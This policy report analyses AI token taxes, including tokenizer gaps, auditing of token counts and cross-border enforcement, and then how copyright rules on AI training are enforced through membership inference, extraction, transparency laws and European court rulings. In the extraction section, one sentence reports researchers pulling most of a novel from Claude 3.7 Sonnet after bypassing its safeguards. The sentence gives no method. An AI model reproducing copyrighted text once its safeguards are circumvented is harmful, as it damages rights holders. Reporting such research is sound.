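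#### One text, two tokenizers

Serval counted the tokens in 1,000 sentences that exist in both English and French. The table multiplies those counts by 1,000 to represent a longer text. It uses invented prices at which two AI companies each charge $92 to read the English version. One company uses OpenAI's o200k tokenizer and charges $4.00 per million tokens, and the other uses Anthropic's current tokenizer and charges about $2.52. The two taxes are the upper limit of Cuban's charge and the 10% surcharge that Weinberg proposes.

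| Text and tokenizer | Tokens | Bill | 50 cents per million tokens | 10% of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, OpenAI | 23.0m | $92.00 | $11.50 | $9.20 |
| English, Anthropic | 36.6m | $92.00 | $18.29 | $9.20 |
| French, OpenAI | 29.8m | $119.30 | $14.91 | $11.93 |
| French, Anthropic | 52.1m | $130.93 | $26.03 | $13.09 |

On the English text, the fixed tax is 59% higher with Anthropic's tokenizer, although both customers pay the same price for the same service. The percentage tax is $9.20 with either tokenizer. Neither tax removes the gap between languages, because the French customer's bill is already 30% or 42% higher and the tax rises with it.

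A percentage tax can widen the language gap. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts under 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by 5,000 English tokens at each turn, with the model rereading everything each time. The French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, so a percentage tax would also have been 2.8 times as high, while a fixed tax per token would have been 1.4 times as high.

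Irwin and colleagues would handle these differences with a separate rate for each combination of model family and language. Seven tokenizers and 125 languages would need 875 rates, and the tax office would have to revise some whenever a company changed its tokenizer. Someone would also have to record the language of every request, which would mean either reading customers' messages or trusting the company's own figures.

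### Falling prices and changing units

Friedman also says token prices fall 200-fold a year, which would make a fixed tax "confiscatory". That figure probably comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracked the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given score on a test. Its median estimate was a 50-fold fall each year, with a range from 9-fold to 900-fold. The median reached 200-fold only when the researchers used data from January 2024 onward. The data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

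Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The prices of cheap models halved every 1.1 years. At that rate, a price of $4 per million tokens would fall to 50 cents, the level of Cuban's tax, in a little over three years. At 200-fold a year, the same fall would take less than five months. Friedman's objection holds at either speed, but at the slower one Congress would have time to adjust the tax rate.

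A single model's tokens also sell at different prices. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 normally cost $4 per million. They cost $2 if the customer can wait for the answer, $8 if the customer wants it faster, and 20 cents if Anthropic has already stored the text. A fixed tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be about 6% of the highest price and 250% of the lowest.

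A provider can also change how it counts tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it kept the price of $5 per million input tokens but introduced a tokenizer that it said could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that the count for one long document rose from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. A customer sending that document would have paid 46% more, and either kind of tax on it would have risen by the same percentage.

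A company could reduce a fixed tax per token by merging common pairs of tokens. If this halved its token counts and it doubled its price per token, its customers' bills would stay the same and the tax would fall by half. A percentage tax on those bills would not change.

Customers cannot see some of the tokens they pay for. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited in rokosbas' *The Hidden AI Tax*, a model's reasoning tokens are billed as output but do not appear in the answer. In some settings, reasoning can use up to 80% of the allotted tokens. At $40 per million tokens, an answer with 500 visible tokens would cost 2 cents, but 2,000 hidden ones would raise the cost to 10 cents.

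Senator Mark Kelly's bill avoids tokenizers by counting data instead. It defines a unit of processing as "10 kilobytes of binary data", according to the tax columnist Leahey (2026). That is about 2,500 tokens of English, by Anthropic's estimate. No company could change the size of a kilobyte, but the measure has its own distortions. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi or Chinese character takes three. If the bill covers images, a generated one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units and a generated 500-kilobyte novel as 50.

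### Auditing the count

Irwin and colleagues worry that an AI company could charge customers for every token but report fewer to the government. They propose three stages of checks, each used when the one before it fails. They acknowledge that the methods for the first two are "unsolved problems", so a government that introduced the tax now would have to start with the third.

#### Checks by cloud providers

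Most AI companies rent computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. In the first stage, the provider would keep its own record of token use and compare it with what the AI company reported, without reading users' messages. Cloud providers already record how much computing their customers use and for what kind of work.

Computing records alone would give a poor estimate of token use. A server might generate 1,000 tokens a second when it handles a few requests and 10,000 when it handles many at once, so an hour of use could produce 3.6 million tokens or 36 million. Billing records do not always show tokens either. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic converts their use into "consumption units" worth one cent each and applies any discount by reporting fewer units, so two customers who use the same number of tokens can have different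 unit totals.

The cloud provider may not be independent, either. Google runs its own models on its own computers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI companies that rent from them. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that is both the cloud provider and the AI developer, but it would then be checking itself.

An outside auditor could recount visible text with the provider's tokenizer. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) compares the counts that companies reported for Ukrainian news articles with a local recount. But Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, so Serval had to send 7,991 requests to Anthropic's own counting service to measure Claude. Anthropic says the service's counts are estimates. Serval also had to work out that the service adds seven tokens to each message, after first assuming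 eight. Requests can also include text the customer never wrote, such as the 286 tokens of instructions that Anthropic adds when Claude Opus 5.5 uses outside tools.

Researchers have had some success detecting false counts. In 2025 Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that an auditor sending test requests could catch a provider misreporting its output tokens after checking fewer than about 70 answers. Guoheng Sun and colleagues detected inflated counts of hidden reasoning tokens up to 94.7% of the time, but their method needs the provider to supply coded fingerprints of the hidden text. This research mainly addresses companies that overcharge customers by counting too many tokens. A company evading tax would count too few, and could leave some of the hidden text out of what it gave the auditor.

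Irwin and colleagues suggest several lines of research that could help. One is watermarking, which puts a statistical pattern into a model's choice of words. The pattern might show which model produced an answer, and so whether a company secretly used a cheaper model than the one it reported. Another is the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can sign a record of what it has run so that the machine's owner cannot alter the record. Researchers still have to show that such chips can count tokens at scale without slowing the service or exposing customers' data.

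#### Norm rates

If the first check failed, the government would charge the company for a typical number of tokens for its kind of model. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway's oil tax. Since the 1970s a Norwegian government council has set a "norm price" for crude oil, and companies calculate their taxable income from it, whatever price appears on their invoices. This stops a company from moving profit out of Norway by selling oil cheaply to its own refinery abroad.

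The comparison with Norway's oil tax is weaker than it looks because Norway estimates only the price, which it can base on sales between independent companies, and measures the number of barrels. A norm for tokens would estimate the quantity, and token use varies far more between requests than the price of similar oil does between sales.

A norm would limit cheating but not prevent it. Suppose the norm is 2,000 tokens per answer and applies to any company that reports an average below 1,500. A company whose customers ask short questions and use only 500 tokens per answer would owe four times what it should. A company whose agents average 6,000 could report 1,600 and pay tax on about a quarter of its use. The government would also need a reliable count of the answers, and that number too would come from the company.

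#### Inspecting the model

In the last stage, the law would require a company to show outside auditors how it generates and counts its output. The auditors could run a sample of requests through the real model and tokenizer, count the hidden reasoning, and compare the result with the company's records. This is the only stage that could work today, but companies would resist it because it would expose their trade secrets. CryptoNewz reports a related objection to Cuban's proposal from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who warned that it would need new infrastructure for federal tracking of AI use.

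#### Auditing sales instead

Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of the customer's bill, so their tax needs much less of this machinery than they suggest. If a company bills $1 million, a 10% tax is $100,000 however many tokens the bill covers. Auditors would check invoices and bank receipts, as they do for other sales taxes. Hidden reasoning tokens also matter less, because the company can profit from them only by charging for them, and the charge appears on the bill.

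AI services with no separate price are hard to tax. Suppose a software company sells an office package with AI features for $30 a month and attributes only $3 of that to the AI. A 10% tax on that portion would be 30 cents. If the company also sells the AI and the ordinary package separately for $20 each, the tax office could assign half of the $30 to the AI and collect $1.50. If it never sells them separately, the tax office would have to estimate a value. A free chatbot has no bill to tax. The token measure in H.R. 10044 would cover it, but would bring back the counting problem for companies whose tokens are worth much more than their revenue.

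### Three cases across borders

Friedman's last objection is that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones. Under a 10% tax, a US hospital buying $1,000 of AI from an American seller would pay $1,100, while a French seller could still charge $1,000.

Under the destination principle, which taxes a sale where the customer is, both sellers would charge the hospital $1,100. An American company selling to a hospital in Lyon would owe no US tax on that sale, though France could tax it. The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would follow this principle because a company can easily move its computing. Anthropic, for example, normally processes requests wherever it has capacity and charges 10% extra to keep them in the United States.

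#### A customer who buys from a foreign provider

VAT already works this way for digital services. An American company that sells subscriptions to households in the European Union registers with the tax office of one member country and files a return every quarter. If it sells €20 monthly subscriptions to 10,000 people in France and 10,000 in Germany, it owes €40,000 a month at the French rate of 20% and €38,000 at the German rate of 19%. The tax office where it registered passes the money on. The seller works out where each customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's country and the location of the internet connection.

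Argentina requires card issuers to collect VAT on payments to listed foreign digital companies. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, US states have been able to make sellers with no local office collect sales tax.

These systems work best with large companies that want to keep selling in the country. A small foreign reseller that takes cryptocurrency could ignore the law, and the tax office would have little to seize. A household would probably not buy from such a reseller to save $2 a month on a $20 subscription, but a company spending millions might.

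When a business buys from a foreign supplier, VAT rules usually make the buyer responsible for the tax. A German carmaker that buys AI from an American company declares the VAT itself and normally deducts the same amount on the same return. A government could collect a token tax from businesses the same way, except that they could not reclaim it. Tax inspectors could find the purchase in the carmaker's accounts, since the carmaker would want to deduct the cost from its taxable profit.

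#### A firm that runs an open-weight model

If an insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no sale for a percentage tax to cover. H.R. 10044 would tax the insurer if the model reduced the insurer's workforce costs. Any tax on in-house use depends on the insurer to report that use, since no seller has a matching record.

Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced AI chips, perhaps with devices on the chips that track how companies use them. A registry could help find a large data center running models in secret. It would miss smaller open-weight models that run on office computers, and it would have to distinguish taxable AI from other work on the same chips. If the insurer rented its servers from a cloud company, the rental could be taxed, but it is a sale of computing, so the token tax would partly become a compute tax.

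The size of this gap depends on the rate. For a company that spends $500,000 a year on AI services, a 3% tax costs $15,000 and a 10% tax costs $50,000. Either is probably less than the salary of an engineer to run the company's own model, so the tax alone would rarely persuade it to switch. A company that spends $50 million would save $5 million by avoiding a 10% tax, enough to hire a whole team. The largest customers would therefore have the most reason to avoid the tax by running their own models.

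#### A multinational that buys AI elsewhere

A multinational could set up a subsidiary in a country with no token tax and have it buy $10 million of AI for employees in Chicago and Leeds. Because the seller would invoice the subsidiary, a 10% tax based on the billing address would raise nothing from the sale instead of $1 million.

VAT has the same problem, but most companies can reclaim VAT, so they gain little by avoiding it. A token tax without refunds would make the arrangement profitable. Governments could respond by taxing what the subsidiary charges the offices that use the AI. The subsidiary might then undercharge them, or sell them a finished service such as claims processing without saying how much of the price was for AI.

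An unrelated company could do the same. If an American insurer sent its claims to a firm in India that used AI to process them, the insurer would import a finished service and buy no tokens. An insurer that used AI to process its claims in the United States would pay the tax. A VAT would apply to the full value of the imported service, but a token tax would need an estimate of how much AI was used to produce it, much as a tax on steel would need an estimate of the steel in every imported car.

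Irwin and colleagues would exempt business purchases, which would remove the problem posed by multinationals and most of the problem posed by self-hosting, since nearly all self-hosters are businesses. The exemption would also leave out most of the sales that Greg Casar and Tom Steyer want to tax. A tax on business use of AI would be much harder to enforce across borders than a tax on households, and the companies that would owe the most would be the best equipped to avoid it.

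### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Several countries have tried to tax foreign technology companies on their local sales. A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue a large company earns from a country's users, whether or not it makes a profit there. Britain's 2% tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services and more than £25 million from British users, and it exempts the first £25 million of British revenue. A company with £1 billion of British revenue from these services would owe 2% of £975 million, or £19.5 million.

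The United States objects that these taxes mainly affect American companies. In 2019 its trade representative concluded that France's 3% tax discriminated against them, and it threatened tariffs on French goods such as sparkling wine and handbags. In 2021 it announced 25% tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, but immediately suspended them. It dropped the threats later that year, when most of these countries agreed to give up their taxes once a global treaty replaced them.

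The treaty, negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), would let governments tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. The negotiators published a text in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. The treaty's voting rules give the United States enough weight to keep the treaty from taking effect. An agreement in January 2026 concerned the OECD's separate minimum tax on corporate profits and did not revive the treaty.

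Without a treaty, the dispute has returned to tariffs. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with new tariffs and limits on chip exports. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that an emergency-powers law does not authorise tariffs, but the government can still use the trade law it used against France. The table shows how some countries have responded.

| Country | Digital tax | What happened |
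|---|---|---|
| France | 3% of certain digital revenue | Kept the tax despite tariff threats |
| Britain | 2% of certain digital revenue | Kept it in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States |
| Canada | 3% of certain digital revenue | Announced its repeal in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
| India | 2% on online commerce and 6% on online advertising | Ended the first in 2024 and the second in 2025 |
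| New Zealand | Proposed 3% tax | Withdrew the bill in May 2025 |

A token tax would probably meet the same opposition. The form that is easiest to audit, a percentage of sales to local customers, is close to a digital services tax, which is the form the United States has fought hardest. American companies dominate sales of AI in most countries, and their customers also depend on American chips.

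Irwin and colleagues accept that the United States and China could use their power to block such taxes, and propose that groups of countries act together. They point out that the EU passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. Unlike those laws, though, EU tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide digital services tax in 2018, but a few countries stopped it. France and others then introduced their own taxes.

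The design of the tax could make retaliation less likely. The trade representative criticised France's revenue thresholds because they caught mostly American companies and spared French ones. Irwin and colleagues want a threshold for a similar reason, to protect small domestic firms, so it would invite the same complaint. A tax that applied to every seller would be easier to defend. The United States would also find it harder to object if Congress had passed its own token tax.

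Sean Bray, of the Tax Foundation, told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover instead of creating a separate AI tax. A government that wanted to go further could charge a higher VAT rate on AI. Foreign sellers would use their existing VAT registrations, businesses would reclaim the tax, and domestic companies would pay the same rate as American ones. EU law does not let member countries charge more than their standard rate on particular services, but Britain could.

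## Enforcing training rules across borders

A tax office can check AI sales against invoices, but a novelist has no records to inspect to see whether a company trained AI on her novel. To enforce a right over training, an owner generally has to prove that a company copied the work in a country whose law forbids it. Getty Images, a photo agency, abandoned its main claims against the London company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accused Google of training Gemini on its articles, but an adviser to the EU's top court found no evidence that Google had done so.

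### Testing a finished model

Owners usually learn from leaks or lawsuits that a company used their work. In 2023, for example, The Atlantic published a search tool for Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers had used. Publishers can also look for AI crawlers in their server logs, but the logs don't show what a company did with the pages or whether it copied the same work from other sites.

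#### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data without access to that data. The tester gives the model the text and records the probability it assigns to each token that comes next in it. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so unusually high ones suggest that the model was trained on it. They can also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a standard contract is. Better tests therefore compare the probabilities with those from similar models that were not trained on the text.

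Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data have performed poorly so far. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. A year later Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger test, which requires training many comparison models. In realistic settings, it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

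Suppose a company used one book in ten, and a test of this quality flags 60% of the books it used and 30% of those it did not. Out of 1,000 books, the test would flag 60 that the company used and 270 that it did not, so a flagged book would have an 18% chance of being one the company used.

A publisher could combine many weak results. If the test flagged 600 of its 1,000 articles, and normally flags 30% of unused ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The 30% is hard to establish because it requires similar articles that the company certainly did not use, and often the only candidates are those published after the training. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that this comparison can be very misleading. On several standard test sets, simple programs that examined only the texts, such as the dates in them, separated used from unused texts better than membership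 inference did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest planting evidence instead. A publisher could write 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and hide it in a web page. A model that had not been trained on the page would have only a one in 1,000 chance of finding that string more probable than the other 999. This method doesn't help with works already online, and a developer's cleaning software might delete the string or the model might fail to learn it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after repeating them 100 times.

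#### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. It gives much stronger evidence because a long exact match is unlikely to happen by chance. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right would reproduce a given 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion attempts.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 would reproduce 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, in passages of 50 tokens, at least half the time. The figure was only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the lawsuit against Meta. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models are now out of date.

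Extracting text from a model works best for famous books because they appear many times in the training data. A failed attempt does not show that a book was left out of the data, since a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce it. Even a successful attempt leaves open whether the company bought or pirated the book, and in which country it made the copy.

### Laws that would open the records

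The company's own records would resolve most of these questions. Getty said in a statement carried by BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single AI company, and urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules.

Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work in training could ask the clerk of a US federal court for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records that identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise. This would help the novelist, whose title is easy to search for, more than the illustrator, because the developer would have to find 600 drawings, including copies on other people's websites, among perhaps billions of images.

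The CLEAR Act would require developers to send the Copyright Office a notice summarising the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model, even if no owner had asked. They would also have to file notices for models already on the market. The Office would publish the notices in a database. Because copyright is automatic, nearly every recent web page contains a copyrighted work, so a complete list would run to billions of entries. The usefulness of the notices would depend on how much detail the Office required.

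The EU's AI Act already requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the websites they scraped most heavily. A large company must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took. If it scraped 10 million domains, it could omit nine million, probably including the illustrator's personal site. The news publisher might find its domain on the list but would not learn which articles the company took. Jensen reports that the trade group News Media Europe called the template "alarmingly superficial". The group wants developers to list every domain and answer requests by a deadline, with penalties for those who do not.

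The learnright's auditors would inspect the data itself, using the list of sources that Malone and Pasquale would require developers to keep. They could compare the sources with the registry, but they would see only what the company showed them. Rewards for whistleblowers address that weakness. In Bartz and Kadrey, employees had known for years about the companies' use of pirate libraries, but its full extent emerged only when the courts made the companies disclose internal documents.

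Rewards would also affect how large penalties need to be. If a licence costs $100 million and a company that trains without one has a 20% chance of being caught, any penalty below $500 million makes cheating cheaper on average than buying the licence. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%, the threshold would fall to $200 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Under a similar scheme, an employee whose report led to the collection of a $200 million penalty could expect at least $20 million.

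| Measure | Who sees the information | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | An owner with a subpoena | Whether the developer used that owner's works | Works whose owners have no reason to suspect anything |
| CLEAR Act | The public | A summary of the copyrighted works used | Individual works, if the summary is general |
| EU AI Act | The public | Main datasets and most heavily scraped websites | Individual works and smaller sites |
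| Learnright audit | Auditors | Registered works used without a licence | Unregistered works, and data the company hides |

Some European politicians would instead shift the burden of proof to AI developers. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that an AI system had used a work if evidence about its development or output made this likely. The developer could then use its records to show otherwise. Jensen's draft resolution for the Council of Europe would apply a presumption only to companies that broke transparency rules, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, lists such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development. The presumption would be hardest on small developers that trained on someone else's dataset and could not say what was in it.

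### National rules on training

Each country's copyright law generally governs copying within its territory. A company that needs permission to copy a novel in Sydney can therefore rent computers in Singapore and copy it there.

| Place | Commercial training without permission | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Lawful access |
| Japan | Allowed, with no opt-out | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
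| Singapore | Allowed, with no opt-out | Lawful access; no knowing use of infringing copies |
| United Kingdom | Not allowed if it involves copying in the UK | Exception for non-commercial research only |
| Australia | Not allowed if it involves copying in Australia | The government has ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception |

The EU has a second exception, without an opt-out, for research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries. The first European ruling on AI datasets relied on it. The German nonprofit LAION had downloaded a photographer's picture while building a collection of links to images for AI training, and a Hamburg court allowed this in 2024. Jensen reports that the judges rejected the argument that the commercial exception cannot cover generative AI because lawmakers in 2019 had not foreseen the technology. They pointed out that the AI Act requires developers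 to respect opt-outs made under that exception. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025.

Japan's exception covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work, such as counting word patterns in a novel. Under 2024 guidance from the government's culture agency, the exception may not cover a developer that trains a model further on one artist's pictures in order to reproduce their expression, or one that copies a database whose owner sells it for analysis.

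Singapore's 2021 law permits copying for "computational data analysis", and a contract cannot override that permission. A news site whose terms forbid AI training therefore could not rely on them in Singapore. It could still put its articles behind a paywall, because a developer that bypasses the paywall does not have lawful access, which the law requires.

In December 2024, the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out like the EU's. The consultation drew 11,500 responses and strong opposition from creators. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, and the old law remains in force. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition in Australia to the options the government there is considering.

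### Court rulings in London, Munich and Luxembourg

After dropping its claim about training, Getty tried to use the rules on imports. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was such an article because people in Britain could download it. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), if Getty had won, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have become infringing once somebody downloaded it in the UK.

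In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an article but rejected the rest of the argument. DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) quotes her finding that the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that using infringing copies to make something does not make the product an infringing copy.

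Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal. Even a win would not settle whether training in Britain is lawful. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes that no judge has ruled on this question, and concludes that companies can train abroad beyond the reach of UK copyright law.

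A week after the High Court's ruling, a regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion in a case about memorised song lyrics. GEMA, the German collecting society, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the words of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The judges held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, and that both the parameters and the answers infringed copyright. They also held that the text-and-data-mining exception did not apply, because it permits copying for analysis, and keeping the lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis. The court granted GEMA an injunction and damages, and its judgment was open to appeal.

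The two rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The High Court found that the image generator before it contained no pictures, while the Munich court had evidence of a chatbot reproducing lyrics. It would be hard to say that a model stores nothing if it can recite nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, so a British court might well follow Munich in such a case. The High Court's reasoning would apply to most works, because extraction recovers very little of them.

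#### Like Company v. Google

The first generative-AI case at the EU's Court of Justice concerns Gemini's training and its answers. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, published on November 3, 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and advised the judges not to answer them. He added that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training.

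That rule has limits. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that publishers could still opt out. The judges have yet to rule, and the opinion does not bind them, although they often follow such advice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional.

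Szpunar's reasoning conflicts with an argument that AI companies would prefer. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training is not itself reproduction because it records statistical patterns. If that were right, a developer would need no exception for the training itself, and an opt-out would restrict only the copying beforehand. Szpunar treats training on works as involving reproduction, which is lawful under the exception and therefore subject to its opt-out.

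He was more favourable to publishers on retrieval. A chatbot that fetches an article can infringe a press publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or other block, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs to read the original. The facts in the article remain free to use. Like Company's example probably fails this test, because Gemini, asked about a report that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, described a pool that the article never mentioned.

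A publisher may find retrieval easier to challenge across borders than training. It can see the answers a chatbot gives readers in its own country, and Szpunar considers that EU press law can apply to those answers without exceeding its territorial scope. The publisher does not have to find out where the developer trained the model.

### The EU AI Act's claim over foreign training

The EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. According to the act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. The act allows the Commission to start fining companies in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027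 to comply.

Whether the recital works is disputed. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties. The binding article requires compliance with EU copyright law, which has traditionally covered only copying in the EU. A developer that made its copies in Japan could therefore argue that its policy complied, because no EU copyright rule applied to them. In January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for EU copyright law to cover every generative AI system on the EU market, regardless of where its developer trained it. This request would be largely unnecessary if the law were already clear. The committee's report cannot change the law, because only the Commission can propose legislation.

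The EU rule also raises an objection of principle, because it would give a French publisher's refusal effect in Osaka even though Japan's parliament decided that owners should not be able to refuse training. If other countries did the same, a developer selling worldwide would have to follow the strictest rule on each point. Supporters can reply that every country sets conditions for products sold there, such as exhaust limits on imported cars. The comparison is imperfect because an imported car pollutes the air where people drive it, whereas the copying is over before anyone in France uses the model. A better argument for the EU rule is that a chatbot trained in Osaka competes with a French author's novels as much as one trained in Lyon does, and French developers would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to respect refusals.

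The act gives an author no right to damages if a developer ignores her opt-out, so she depends on the Commission to enforce it. Developers that sign a voluntary code commit to following websites' instructions to crawlers and avoiding pirate sites. Jensen reports that most major AI companies accepted the act's implementing measures, but Meta did not.

Companies can also avoid a jurisdiction's rules by not releasing their models there. In 2024 Meta declined to release a Llama model that handled images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Data protection law was probably the main obstacle, but a strict copyright rule could have the same effect.

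### One model in three cities

Suppose a company in Osaka trains a model on 10 million web pages and 50,000 e-books it has bought, including a novel by a French writer. Her publisher has refused AI training in a machine-readable notice. The company sells a chatbot from servers in Japan to customers in Paris, London and New York, and lets them download a smaller version.

In Japan the training is probably lawful. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, entitles the novelist to the same protection as Japanese authors, but they cannot refuse to have their work used for training either. The table shows her position in the other three places.

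| | Paris | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copying in Osaka | Generally outside French copyright law, though the AI Act expects the company to respect her refusal | Outside UK copyright law | Outside US copyright law |
| The version people download | Infringes if it contains her text, on the Munich court's reasoning | Lawful under the Getty ruling unless it contains a copy | Depends on whether it contains a copy |
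| An answer that recites pages of the novel | She can sue | She can sue | She can sue, and the company may plead fair use |
| Official help with evidence | The public summary of training content | None | A subpoena, if the TRAIN Act passes |

US law has an import rule much like Britain's. The US rule covers copies whose making would have infringed copyright if US law had applied. If the company stored the e-books on a server in Virginia or trained the model further there, it would be making copies in the United States, so it would lose much of its protection in New York and have to rely on fair use.

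If the chatbot gives readers the novel's plot and atmosphere but not its wording, the novelist has no copyright claim in any of the cities. Supporters of a training right worry most about this kind of competition. Malone and Pasquale's article does not explain whether the learnright would apply to a model trained abroad. If it covered only training in the United States, the Osaka company could sell in New York without a licence while American rivals paid for one.

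A company could try to avoid a country's law by refusing customers there, and courts have not settled how far that protects it. A Court of Justice case about Anne Frank's manuscripts concerns online material that a website blocks in some countries. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* discusses whether a service must target a country before its copyright law applies, and notes Szpunar's suggestion in an earlier case that being accessible from the country might be enough. The question matters for an open-weight model that anyone in Paris can download from a foreign website, but hardly for a subscription advertised in French and priced in euros.

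### Market-access rules, import bans and treaties

A country could make compliance a condition of sale, as the EU has tried to do. Such rules are most likely to work on large companies that want European customers and have European assets a regulator can seize. They do little about an anonymous group that publishes an open-weight model. Regulators would also again face the problem of proving what went into a model, this time one trained in another country. The EU's deforestation regulation faces a similar difficulty. It bars coffee, beef and other goods produced on recently cleared land anywhere in the world, and requires importers to supply the location of the farms. The EU has postponed it twice, partly because importers struggled to trace their suppliers, and a dataset has far more suppliers than a coffee importer does.

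Regulators could limit the burden by asking only whether the developer had obeyed machine-readable refusals and avoided known pirate collections. An auditor can check both using the developer's crawler software and list of sources, without identifying every author. Requiring a licence for every registered work would mean a much larger search, although auditors could use the registry to see which works to look for.

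Import bans do not fit software well. The US International Trade Commission can block imports that infringe copyright, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power covers only physical things. The case concerned digital models of teeth that a company had sent from Pakistan to Texas. The commission could apparently stop a hard drive containing the Osaka model but not a download of it. Courts could order internet providers to block the service, as European courts do with pirate sites. But pirate sites exist to distribute infringing copies, and it would be very hard to justify blocking a chatbot over one novel when millions of people use it for other things.

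A treaty could remove the incentive to move training abroad. Existing treaties limit national copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Some European creators argue that exceptions for AI training break this rule. A government could bring such a complaint about Japan to the World Trade Organization, but its case would be uncertain. Szpunar concluded that the same test does not prevent the EU's exception from covering training, though Japan's is broader because it has no opt-out. A country with a generous exception could also expose itself to a similar complaint.

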